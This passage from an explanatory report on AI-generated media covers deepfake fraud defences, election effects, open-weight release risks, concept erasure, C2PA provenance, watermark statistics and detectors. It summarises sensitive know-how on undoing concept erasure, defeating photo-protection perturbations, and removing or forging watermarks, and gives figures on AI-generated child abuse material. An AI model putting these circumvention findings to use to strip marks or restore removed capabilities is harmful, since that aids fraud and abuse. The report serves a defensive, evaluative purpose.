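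Estimates from companies that sell advice or protection should be treated with more caution. The consultancy Deloitte projected, based on assumptions about growth, that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* includes an estimate from the security company Doppel that fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake. People would do much better by guessing in a test with equal numbers of real and fake recordings, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how Doppel measured it.

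Knowing the person on the screen may not help much in spotting a fake. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people couldn't tell ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities from real ones. The result may not apply to a typical finance director, who appears in far fewer training pictures, but a fraudster can give the model reference images from the company's website.

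### Checks that don't depend on spotting the fake

The most useful defence against a false video call is to end it and ring the person back on a number from the company's own records, since a number given during the call could belong to the fraudster. Arup's employee could have done this before the first transfer. A message through a separate company account would serve the same purpose.

A private question can also work. In 2024 a Ferrari executive got a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. But people may forget to ask under pressure, and social media posts give away many possible answers.

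A call-back helps only if staff make it. Suppose a fraudster has a 5% chance of convincing any one employee and tries 60 companies, which gives about a 95% chance of at least one success. If employees make the call 90% of the time and it always exposes the fraud, the chance per company falls to 0.5% and the overall chance to about 26%. Companies can reduce the risk further by setting their payment software to hold large transfers until a second person approves them. This delays some urgent payments, and it adds little protection if the second person just trusts the first.

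Other kinds of evidence need a different second source:

| Evidence | Independent check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expense receipt | Match it to a company card payment | Cash purchases leave no such record |
| Photograph of a damaged car | Inspect the car or ask the repair shop | Costs too much for small claims |
| Passport | Read the signed data on its chip | Older documents and some phones don't support this |
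| Official memo | Ask the agency named on it | The agency may take days to answer |
| Claim about voting | Ask the local election office | Few people will check before sharing it |

The passport chip is particularly strong evidence because the issuing government signs its data with a secret key. A generator can make a perfect image of a passport page but can't produce a valid signature for the data. The chip still doesn't prove that the person in front of the camera is the passport's owner, so a stolen passport combined with a generated face remains a threat.

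### Small effects on votes, and the cost of doubt

The evidence that generated media changes elections is weak. The Munich Security Conference reviewed the many national elections of 2024 and found that AI disinformation had a negligible impact. It attributed this partly to laws, company rules and technical shortcomings, and partly to how people consume information and decide how to vote. According to PolitiFact, AI didn't drive one of the main pieces of misinformation before the US vote, the false story that immigrants were eating pets. A politician or an anonymous post can start a rumour without a picture. The magician who made a fake robocall in Joe Biden's voice in January 2024 said it had taken 20 minutes and cost $1, so cost was hardly what prevented more of them.

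These findings predate current video generators, and technical flaws in fakes no longer offer much protection. Voters' habits have probably changed less. Most people have a settled party preference, and those who believe a fake about the other party would often have voted against that party anyway. A close local race could be an exception, since a few hundred votes might decide it and few journalists would be available to check a late accusation. The Talarico video's view count doesn't show whether it changed anyone's vote.

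Guilty people may also dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, and researchers call the advantage they gain the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend*, with experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a real scandal misinformation regained some support among people who had read about it, but generally not among people who had watched a video of it. The experiments took place before convincing generated video was widely available, so video may now offer less protection against such false denials. Participants in the Xue study labelled more than a third of real clips as AI, although they had been told to expect fakes.

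Warnings about fakes can add to this doubt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarm about AI and elections could reduce trust in democracy and satisfaction with it. In the earlier example, where 5% of videos are fake, a campaign that made people 10 percentage points more likely to call any video artificial would lead them to reject 5 more fakes and 95 more genuine videos in every 1,000. Advice to check where a video came from would do less damage than advice to look more closely at the footage itself.

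The case for strict controls is stronger for fraud than for mass persuasion, because one successful fake can cost millions and the victim often has no reason to expect it. The evidence that fakes lead people to doubt real footage is weaker, but that doubt could harm people with little power to answer it, such as a tenant with a video of dangerous wiring or a prisoner with footage of a beating. They may have no other evidence of what they filmed, whereas a bank can hold a payment until it has called the customer back.

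## Deciding whether to release the weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer enforce checks that run outside the model, see what people make with it or recall the files. A release therefore needs more testing than the launch of a hosted product, where the company can still fix problems it missed.

### What people gain from open weights

Privacy and low cost are the benefits of releasing the weights that are hardest to get any other way. Someone who runs a model at home to edit medical photographs or pictures of their children doesn't have to trust a provider with them. Small models are also very cheap to run. Microsoft's four-step open model makes a picture in 0.59 seconds on an Nvidia A100 processor, which costs about $0.0003 if the processor rents for $2 an hour and is in constant use. The older Google model that Yang and colleagues tested cost $0.039 per picture,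 more than a hundred times as much, though its pictures may also be better.

Open weights help small companies compete, because few of them could repeat the original training. Tencent started with more than 10 million hours of raw video and kept about 800 million clips, according to the *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report*.

*Mage-Flow*, a paper from Microsoft, makes the research case for releasing weights. It argues that closed systems limit transparency and reproducibility, and that many open models are too large for ordinary laboratories to experiment with. Qwen-Image has 20 billion parameters and HunyuanImage 3.0 has 80 billion, while Mage-Flow has 4 billion and runs in 18 to 20 GB of graphics memory.

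Releasing the weights also helps outside auditors. Yang and colleagues could show that Alibaba's service did all the blocking, and its model none, only because they could run the open model separately. A developer could offer part of this benefit by giving vetted researchers private access to the weights, but it would then be choosing its own auditors.

### How far open models trail

Keeping a model closed protects people only until somebody releases an equally good open one. In November 2025, Tencent's team named three closed video generators, Kling 2.5, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, as the state of the art. A year later, at least one open-weight model was in the top three of a ranking by blind human votes. If that model outranks the leaders of November 2025, as its position suggests, open video models are less than a year behind closed ones.

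The evidence for images is weaker. Alibaba, which developed the open model Qwen-Image-2.1, claims that it beats Google's Nano Banana, but Google has since released Nano Banana 3. The British government's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models in general lag closed ones by several months. For single pictures and short clips, a lag of three months to a year seems a reasonable guess.

The gap is probably wider for harder work. On PVBench's measure of prompt following, the open model Wan2.2 scored 73 against 92 for Seedance 2.5, though Wan2.2 is also older. Voters comparing short clips learn little about how well a model copies a particular person's face and voice from several references, and that ability matters more for impersonation.

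### Why a LoRA needs so little

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might do this to get better anatomical drawings. Training a small add-on called a LoRA achieves much of the same effect and leaves the original weights unchanged.

An add-on for depicting a particular person can be trained on few pictures because the model can already depict how heads turn and how light falls on skin. The add-on only has to supply what distinguishes that person from everyone else. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that many people who shared add-ons depicting real individuals reported using as few as 20 pictures. Training could take 15 minutes on a home computer.

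Ordinary training keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every value it changes, to hold the value itself, its gradient and some running averages. Changing all 4 billion parameters of a small generator would therefore take about 64 GB. A LoRA with 1% as many values takes about 0.6 GB, though training it also requires 8 GB for the frozen model, plus some working space. The finished LoRA file is only about 80 MB, so people can easily copy and share it.

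A shop can use this to put its own chair in every advertisement, but a stalker can also use it to make pictures of a colleague, who then has no provider to complain to.

### What the abuse figures show

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, publishes the most detailed counts. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025. Analysts put 65% of the videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

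The reported growth in AI-generated child sexual abuse material depends on what is counted. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives a 14% rise in the total for 2025. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports that contained such material, and Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%, 2026 Half-Year Figures Top Entire* (2026) counts only images. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* covers children who reported sexual pictures of themselves that they believed were fake.

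| What the IWF counted | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI images and videos | About 7,040 in 2024 | 8,029 in 2025 | +14% |
| AI videos alone | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 | About 265 times as many |
| Reports containing AI material | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 | +154% |
| AI images alone | 4,512 in 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 | +40% in half the time |
| Children's reports of faked pictures | 397 in 2025 | 420 in the first half of 2026 | +6% in half the time |

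*The 2024 total follows from the 14% rise.*

Subtracting the videos suggests that the number of images fell by about a third in 2025, then rose in 2026 to nearly three times the 2025 rate. Swings that large may partly reflect which collections the analysts happened to find. The last row also includes pictures that someone may have altered without AI.

None of these counts identifies the model that made the material. IWF analysts call open models offenders' "tool of choice", and they have seen forums ban members who tried to use hosted services such as Grok Imagine, because a provider could trace them. This is good evidence about those forums but weaker evidence about offenders elsewhere, who may be less careful. Hosted services can also produce sexualised images of children, as Grok did in January.

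The most direct evidence about open models comes from a dark web forum that the analysts examined in December 2025. It offered 202 models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims. Private devices and encrypted networks probably hold many more. Image files sometimes contain metadata identifying the model and add-on used to make them, though offenders can remove it. If the IWF published how often it finds such metadata, and for which models, developers could partly measure how much their own models contribute to the abuse.

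### What the model-sharing sites show

Researchers can link the add-ons on public sites to particular open models. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, and found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024. Of these models, 80% were LoRAs, and people had downloaded the full set 14.9 million times. The subjects included someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also hand-labelled a separate set of 2,083 models of real people from Civitai and Hugging Face, and 96% depicted women.

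Download counts don't show how many images people made, because one person may never open the file and another may use it to make thousands. Most of the tags didn't mention sex, although "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the models. The study shows that a large supply of likenesses existed for open models, but not how much abuse came from it.

In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied demand on Civitai, where users can offer payment for a model or picture they want. They collected 4,847 such requests from October 2023 to January 2025, classed 43% as not safe for work, and confirmed 323, or about 7%, as requests for depictions of real people. The second figure is probably too low because the AI model that sorted the requests refused to process the most explicit pictures, so the researchers had only titles and descriptions for those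 requests.

Requesters had paid out on 84% of the requests, so most offers produced something, but Ghosh and colleagues measured what people asked for, not what they later made. A fifth of the requesters posted about half of the requests. Uploading was also uneven in the Oxford data of Hawkins and colleagues, where one user had posted 975 of the celebrity models. Banning the busiest accounts could therefore remove a lot of material, at least until their owners return under new names.

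These findings also give reason to doubt a common defence of release, that one more open model changes little because so many already exist. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 in August 2024, and uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month. Hawkins and colleagues found that 35% of the FLUX add-ons they examined there were of real people, compared with 11% of those for the older Stable Diffusion family. FLUX may have arrived when interest was growing, so the study can't prove that the release caused the rise. Still, a developer whose model is clearly better or easier to adapt than its open rivals shouldn't assume that releasing it adds no risk.

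### Safeguards inside the weights

Anyone who downloads a model can remove the filters around it, so some developers try to make the model itself less capable of harm. They can filter the training data, which affects everything the model learns. Later, they can use safety fine-tuning, which typically trains the model on pairs of pictures for the same risky prompt, one harmful and one safe, to make it more likely to produce the safe kind. Concept removal targets a chosen subject, such as nudity or a cartoon character.

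The idea of concept removal is to shift the model's prediction for the unwanted concept towards a neutral one and leave its other predictions alone. Let *v* be the velocity that the original model predicts and *v*′ the prediction of the altered model. For an unwanted concept *c*, a neutral concept *n* and other concepts *k*, training reduces

*L* = ‖*v*′(*x*, *t*, *c*) − *v*(*x*, *t*, *n*)‖² + λ‖*v*′(*x*, *t*, *k*) − *v*(*x*, *t*, *k*)‖²

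The first term might make a prompt for a famous cartoon mouse produce an ordinary mouse. The second penalises changes to anything the developer has listed to preserve, and λ scales this penalty.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, 2023) go further and train the model to move away from the concept, like guidance in reverse. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, whose developers had filtered its training data. Removing the concept from version 1.4 reduced nudity more than that filtering had.

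Damage to related concepts follows from how the model represents words. Suppose a method edits one matrix that processes the prompt's vectors. Let *c* be the vector for the unwanted word and *r* the vector for a related word, each of length 1, with a cosine similarity of *s*. The smallest edit that changes the output for *c* by an amount Δ is to add Δ*c*ᵀ to the matrix. That edit also changes the output for *r* by

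Δ*c*ᵀ*r* = *s*Δ

With a similarity of 0.8, the related word receives 80% of the change. This is useful if *r* is another name for the forbidden subject and harmful if it names a similar but permitted one, and the two cases look the same in the matrix. The developer can protect *r* completely, but the edit then has to be 1/√(1 − *s*²) ≈ 1.67 times as large, which may disturb unprotected words. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) found this kind of spillover in practice in *EraseBench*, where removing a subject often worsened pictures of visually similar ones.

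Zhang and colleagues compared nine safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three steered the model during generation, three edited its weights directly and three fine-tuned it. Anyone running the model can turn off the first kind. Fine-tuning handled several kinds of sexual, violent and otherwise disturbing content better than the other approaches. All nine did poorly on copyrighted characters, because the characters vary too much in appearance, and stronger protection usually meant worse pictures. The tests used a 2022 model, so they are a better guide to this trade-off than to how a current model would score.

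Developers also seem to focus their safety work on nudity. In the same benchmark, the open model PixArt produced a risky picture for 21% of explicit sexual prompts but for 53% to 95% of prompts in the other 13 categories. Zhang and colleagues suspect a deliberate safeguard in the weights, though filtered training data could have the same effect.

For open weights, whether a concept stays removed matters more than how well the removal scores on release day. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested seven removal methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* and found that supposedly removed concepts could often return.

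### Does filtered data last longer?

Removing a concept after training is probably easier to undo than leaving it out of the training data. Concept removal changes how a model responds to something it has learned, but much of that learning may remain. A model never trained on the subject would have to learn it from new examples.

The best evidence comes from language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the data before training. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

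Filtering the training data may protect image generators less than language models. Knowledge of biological threats consists of many separate facts, whereas a model may need far fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar visual subject, especially if it has already learned the subject's parts. A reference image can also supply what the training data lacked, much as the prompt did in the language tests. The tests by Cretu and colleagues, in which further training undid even perfect filtering, also support this view.

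Filtering is therefore probably the more durable of the two against someone who only writes prompts, and it delays someone willing to fine-tune. A developer needs to measure that delay, but nobody seems to have published a measurement for current image and video models.

### Protecting one's own photographs

If developers can't guarantee a safe model, people might try to make their own pictures unusable. Protective tools add a change δ to a picture *x*, too small for people to notice, so that a model's encoder *E* represents it as something else. In simplified form, the tool looks for the δ that minimises

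‖*E*(*x* + δ) − *E*(*y*)‖²

Here *y* is a decoy. Shan, Cryan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Glaze for artists in 2023. Its decoy is a version of the same artwork in a different style, so a model that trains on the protected work should learn the wrong style. PhotoGuard, by Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) at MIT, protects photographs against editing. In its simpler form, the decoy can be a plain grey picture, so an editor that relies on the latent lacks information about the person in the photograph and produces an unrealistic result.

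In an early evaluation involving more than 1,000 artists, Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time in normal conditions and more than 85% of the time against the countermeasures its makers tried. Its successors included Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which aims to stop people from fine-tuning a model on someone's face.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) then tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. Ordinary image processing, which required little skill, defeated all three. Updating a tool can counter a known attack, but it can't protect copies that other people have already saved.

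Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues had identified this problem in 2021, in a study of similar tools for blocking facial recognition. Someone protecting a photograph has to settle on one change before posting it, while anyone who wants to misuse the photograph can wait for a better model and try again. If a protection had an independent 90% chance of holding against each of ten later models, it would have only a 35% chance of holding against all ten. Some newer editors are even harder to protect against because they send a picture through both an autoencoder and a vision-language model, and a change aimed at one may leave the other unaffected.

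"Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing", which introduced PhotoGuard, proposed that developers build future models to respond to protections already added to images. A cooperative company could do that, but people could remove the response from an open model by fine-tuning it. Protecting new portraits also does little for someone who already has 20 unprotected ones online. These tools may still deter casual misuse, and an artist loses little by using them, but they can't guarantee that a sensitive photograph is safe to post.

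### A release checklist

A developer deciding on a release should be able to answer for each of these points in writing.

- Compare the model with what people can already download, especially at copying faces, undressing people and imitating voices. A small model that matches existing ones adds less risk than the first open model to do one of these things well.
- Test the bare model, without its filters, and test it again after fine-tuning. Use a harmless stand-in for the forbidden subject and record how many examples and how much computing it takes to bring the subject back. Set the result that would stop the release before running the test.
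- Leave tests for child abuse images to bodies with legal authority. The British government has moved to let designated organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation test models for this.
- Complete the child-safety checks on the training data, because no later step can do that job as well.
- Release in stages. Start with a hosted version, then give vetted outsiders the weights, and publish them only if neither stage reveals a serious problem. Each stage needs a fixed length and a named person who can say no. One leaked copy ends the process, so the tests that matter most belong in the first stage.
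- Consider holding back a component. A video model may be useful to researchers without the part that copies a voice from a recording.
- Ship the safety classifiers and marking tools with the weights, switched on. An abuser will remove them, but a company building a legitimate product has reason to keep them.
- Choose hosting sites that enforce rules on add-ons as well as on the original model. When Hawkins and colleagues did their research, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them, and Hugging Face required consent but seemed to act mainly on complaints. The researchers suggest requiring evidence of consent before a site hosts a model of a real person.
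- Expect displacement. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, and two months later 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Sites could share fingerprints of removed files to make this harder.
- Check the law in each country. Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to generate child abuse material, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). In March 2026 the United States had no federal law explicitly against such models, and the EU was still negotiating one.
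- Pay someone to count harmful add-ons every month after release and to request their removal. The count can't undo the release, but it should help decide whether the next model's weights go out at all.

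## Marking outputs and tracing where they came from

Most people who receive a generated picture have only the file, but four methods can help them find out where it came from. A company can put a visible label on the picture, attach provenance metadata to the file or hide a watermark in the pixels. The fourth method, automated detection, doesn't need the company's help because it looks for traces that generators leave by accident.

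| Method | What a positive result supports | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Somebody put a label on this picture | Cropping removes it, and anyone can add one to a real photograph |
| Provenance metadata | The holder of a particular signing key made these statements about exactly this file | Screenshots and many uploads remove it |
| Watermark | The picture probably passed through a particular company's system | Heavy editing or an attack can weaken it, and attackers can sometimes copy it |
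| Detector | The picture resembles the generated pictures the detector learned from | New generators leave different traces, and some real photographs look similar |

None of the four checks can show that a picture's caption is true. A real photograph of a flood in one country would pass all of them even if its caption placed the flood in another.

### How C2PA signs a picture

C2PA is an open standard for provenance metadata, named after the industry group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The public name for its records is Content Credentials. Suppose a hosted generator has just made a picture of two people embracing. Signing it takes four steps:

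1. The provider's software writes a list of statements about the picture, such as which tool made it, when, and that an AI model created it.
2. The software computes a hash of the image data, a number of fixed length that changes completely if even one bit of the data changes. It also computes a hash of each statement.
3. It collects the hashes in one record and signs that record with a private key that only the provider holds.
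4. It attaches the statements, the signed record and a certificate to the file. The certificate contains the matching public key and the provider's name, and an outside authority has signed it. The whole package is the manifest.

To check the file, another program recomputes the hashes, tests the signature with the public key and compares the certificate with a list of trusted issuers. If somebody has changed a pixel or copied the manifest onto a different picture, the hashes no longer match. The checker described in OpenAI's *Content provenance* classifies a manifest as trusted, valid, invalid or not present. It attributes a picture to OpenAI only if the manifest is trusted or valid, names OpenAI as the issuer and records AI generation.

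Editing software that supports the standard can add a new manifest and keep the old one inside it, so a file can carry its whole history. Cameras can sign photographs too.

The signature shows who made the statements, but the signer can still be wrong. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer showed that its Z6III camera could put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken. Nikon then revoked its certificates, which also affected customers who had done nothing wrong.

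Metadata is also easy to lose by accident. It is stored in the file alongside the pixels, so a screenshot does not copy it. Uploading, resizing or converting a file can remove or break it, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Some files never had any metadata to lose. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to pictures and videos from its AI site, although Meta is on C2PA's steering committee.

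### Hiding a mark in the pixels

A watermark survives a screenshot because it is part of the picture. A builder can add it during generation or afterwards.

Some methods that work during generation put a secret pattern in the starting noise. A detector finds the pattern by running the generation process backwards and examining the recovered noise, which takes a lot of computation. Stable Signature, a 2023 method from Meta and the French research institute Inria, instead retrains the decoder, the part of the autoencoder that turns latents into pixels, so that every decoded picture contains a 48-bit mark. Someone with the weights can avoid the mark by swapping in an unmarked decoder.

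Google's SynthID works on the finished picture. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the design. One network, *f*, makes small changes to a picture *x*, and a second, *g*, decides whether a picture contains the mark. During training, the software applies a random edit τ, such as a crop or a colour change, to marked and unmarked pictures. It then adjusts both networks to reduce

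loss[*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), marked] + loss[*g*(τ(*x*)), unmarked]

while keeping the visible difference between *x* and *f*(*x*) below a set limit. A higher limit would make the mark easier to detect but also easier to see.

Google chose this approach because one system can mark the output of every generator Google runs, now or in the future. Marking adds time because it can't begin until an image is finished, and the team aimed to keep this extra time below 10% of the generation time. Detection also has to be fast, because the team expects websites and search engines to run detectors far more often than generators add marks.

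### Detection as a statistical test

Suppose a company hides the same 48 secret bits in all its pictures. A decoder reads 48 bits from any picture, marked or not, and the company compares them with the secret. For an unmarked picture, each bit has a 50% chance of matching, as if the decoder had tossed a coin. The chance of at least *k* matches is

*P* = [C(48, *k*) + C(48, *k* + 1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸

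where C(48, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 48. For *k* = 41, the top line adds up to 87,825,941 and the bottom is about 281 trillion. *P* is therefore about 3.1 in 10 million, and a billion unmarked pictures would produce about 310 false alarms.

Editing damages real marks, so a stricter threshold misses more of them. The last column below assumes that an edit gives each bit an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

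| Matches required | False alarms per billion unmarked pictures | Marked pictures missed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 38 of 48 | About 30,800 | 0.7% |
| 41 of 48 | About 310 | 10% |
| 44 of 48 | About 1 | 53% |

The right threshold depends on the use. A newsroom that will investigate further can accept some false alarms, but a platform that automatically labels billions of uploads would wrongly label thousands of people's photographs at the loosest setting.

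A longer mark eases this trade-off. With 136 bits and a threshold of 102 matches, the detector would raise about two false alarms per billion unmarked pictures and miss fewer than one mark in a million after the same edit. But more bits are harder to embed without making the mark visible or fragile.

The coin-toss assumption is also too neat. Gowal and colleagues point out that real decoders' bits usually don't behave like fair coins, so they prefer to measure false alarms directly. They run the detector on *n* pictures known to be unmarked, count how many score at least as high as the picture in question, and compute

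*p* = (1 + count) / (*n* + 1)

A small *p* means that an unmarked picture would rarely score so high. With 10,000 comparison pictures, *p* can't fall below about 1 in 10,000. To support a false-alarm rate of 3.1 in 10 million, a company would need more than three million comparison pictures. Google can run a similar test against marked pictures and let the detector give no answer when neither test gives a clear result.

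### SynthID's results

By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID. The published tests cover SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, which stores 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of edit to 10,000 photographs and set each detector's false-alarm rate to 0.1%. SynthID-O performed best overall, followed by Meta's Watermark Anything (WAM).

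| Edits | SynthID-O detected | WAM detected |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.6% |
| All kinds, greatest strength | 99.7% | 83.4% |
| Rotation, cropping and similar, greatest strength | 99.97% | 76.0% |
| Several edits combined, greatest strength | 98.1% | 56.0% |

The results are strong, but Google tested its own system on edits it chose. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean a million false alarms per billion unmarked pictures, so a platform would need a much stricter threshold, which would lower the detection rates.

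Reading the hidden message is harder than detecting that a mark exists. After edits of random strength, SynthID-O read 99.59% of individual bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would read the whole 136-bit message correctly about 57% of the time (0.9959¹³⁶). The true figure may be higher, because errors probably cluster in a few badly damaged pictures. Still, a company that wants to store an identifier needs to use some of the bits to correct errors in the others.

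### OpenAI's two marks

OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to its images since 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT and its developer service, and in July it extended them to audio. The metadata can record the issuer, the model and the time. The watermark carries less information but may survive if the metadata is lost.

Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's public checker. A positive result means that an OpenAI tool probably processed the file, but OpenAI stresses that the result doesn't show how much of the picture the tool made. The signals contain nothing about the user or the prompt, so a victim can't use them to find out who made a fake.

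The checker only looks for OpenAI's marks, so a journalist with a suspicious picture has to try several companies' tools. OpenAI offers higher usage limits to newsrooms, fact-checkers and regulators, but not for commercial fraud prevention, so an insurer with thousands of photographs of damaged cars would have to stay within the standard limits. OpenAI has reason to restrict access, because repeated queries can help someone work out how to remove a mark.

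### Removing and copying marks

Ordinary edits are a much easier test for a watermark than a deliberate attack. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used generative models to rebuild marked pictures. This removed 93–99% of the marks from one scheme, RivaGAN, whereas simpler attacks removed no more than 3%. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2024) attacked several schemes without access to their detectors. Even the most resistant scheme then detected only 43% of its marked pictures.

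These tests don't give a removal rate for SynthID. Google trained it to resist some weaker rebuilding attacks, and Gowal and colleagues say they aim to make attacks too expensive to run at scale. They consider perfect security impossible and don't publish attackers' success rates. The 99.98% is therefore best read as a result for accidental damage.

An attacker may also want to add a watermark. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024), Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues showed that an attacker may need only one marked picture to copy some kinds of watermark onto a real photograph. The best-known success rate for forgery comes from text. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev forged or removed text watermarks more than 80% of the time on average, for less than $50.

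SynthID makes its mark harder to copy from one picture to another by making the mark depend on the picture's content. A provider can also keep a compact fingerprint of every picture it generates, and count a picture as its own only if it carries the mark and matches a stored fingerprint. This would expose a mark copied onto an unrelated photograph, but the provider has to store billions of fingerprints, and chance matches become more common as the collection grows.

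### What a missing or false mark means

A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is real. The picture may have come from an open-weight model with its marking tool switched off, a company the checker doesn't cover, or an older model. For example, OpenAI's current coverage excludes images made with gpt-image-1 or gpt-image-1.5 through its developer service.

Suppose half of 1,000 doubtful pictures are generated, and a checker can detect a mark in 60% of those. It finds 300, leaving 200 generated pictures and 500 real ones, so about 29% of the pictures without a detected mark are generated. If only 20% of the generated pictures have a detectable mark, that share rises to 44%. It could be higher still among harmful pictures, because the people most determined to deceive are the most likely to choose a generator that doesn't mark its output.

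A false mark can also discredit a genuine picture, and sometimes a real watermark can too. If a tenant photographs dangerous wiring and brightens the picture with an AI editor, the result may carry an AI company's watermark, which the landlord can cite as proof that the picture is fake. C2PA metadata can show whether the tool created the picture or edited it, but a watermark alone may not. The tenant's best evidence is the original file, preferably signed by the camera.

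### Detectors that look for traces

A detector for unmarked pictures is a classifier trained on real and generated examples. It may learn, for instance, that one generator leaves a faint regular pattern when it enlarges a latent. A new generator with a different autoencoder may not leave that pattern.

In 2024, OpenAI reported that a detector for its own DALL·E 3 recognised about 98% of that model's pictures and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of real ones, but flagged only 5–10% of pictures from other companies' models. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online during 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from real media, scores were 45% lower for images and 50% lower for video than on older tests. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts.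 Generators have changed a great deal since then, so a buyer should test any detector on pictures from current models.

Detectors also mistake real pictures for AI-generated ones. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five leading tools for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The tools called authentic images AI-generated 13.33% of the time, and the worst tool did so 40% of the time. These percentages are consistent with as few as 15 real images per tool, so the rates may be uncertain. Even a 5% rate would be too high for a platform that removed flagged pictures automatically. Such mistakes also add to the liar's dividend, which is the advantage liars gain when they can plausibly dismiss real evidence as fake.

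### Asking a chatbot

Many people ask chatbots whether a picture is real. In the election study described earlier, the Brennan Center gave its fake images, video and audio back to the chatbots. Most failed to recognise the material as AI-generated, even when they had made it themselves, according to Ahmed. The researchers repeated the test after California's disclosure law took effect. In October, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots still weren't checking for the digital labels the law requires.

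This result is only weak evidence of whether the labels were there. A chatbot normally judges a picture by its visible contents, and a good watermark is designed to be invisible. To find one, the chatbot has to send the original file to a separate detector and read the result. A company that already runs a detector could connect it to its chatbot, but the chatbot would still miss most fakes made elsewhere.

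Chatbots also do badly at tracing real photographs. A report by the news agency AFP, carried by RNZ (2025), describes a test in which Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten pictures by photojournalists. All seven failed to identify correctly where the pictures came from. AFP also traced a fake photograph with more than a million views to a web developer in the Philippines, who had made it "for fun" with Google's Nano Banana. He added an "AI generated" note to his post after seeing how widely it had spread.

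### Separating real abuse images from generated ones

Child abuse investigators can prioritize cases better if they can tell photographs from generated pictures, because a new photograph may show a child who is still in danger. As generated material increases, investigators have to examine more pictures to find those children.

gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November 2026 classifier, described earlier as a tool for finding abuse images, also distinguishes real images from generated ones, and that OpenAI will help train police to use AI tools. Watermarks would be little help with abuse images, since offenders prefer open models and have a strong reason to remove marks.

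Labelling a real photograph as generated is the more serious error, because a child may wait longer for help, while labelling a generated image as real loses an investigator some time. If 500 of 10,000 reported images were photographs of real abuse and the classifier mislabelled 5% of them, 25 would end up in the generated pile. Investigators can safely use the classifier to choose which images to examine first, but not to discard the rest. gen-ai.news gives no error rate for this distinction, so each organisation would have to measure it on its own cases.

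Police may still need to identify a child from a generated image, because offenders can train models on photographs of real abuse, as IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) warns.

### What the law requires

California, the European Union and China now require companies to mark generated media, but they rely on different methods.

| Place | Who must act | Main duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
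| California | Makers of publicly accessible generators | Hidden disclosure and a free checking tool | 2 August 2026; smaller makers from 30 September |
| California | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Show provenance data and avoid removing it | 1 January 2027 |
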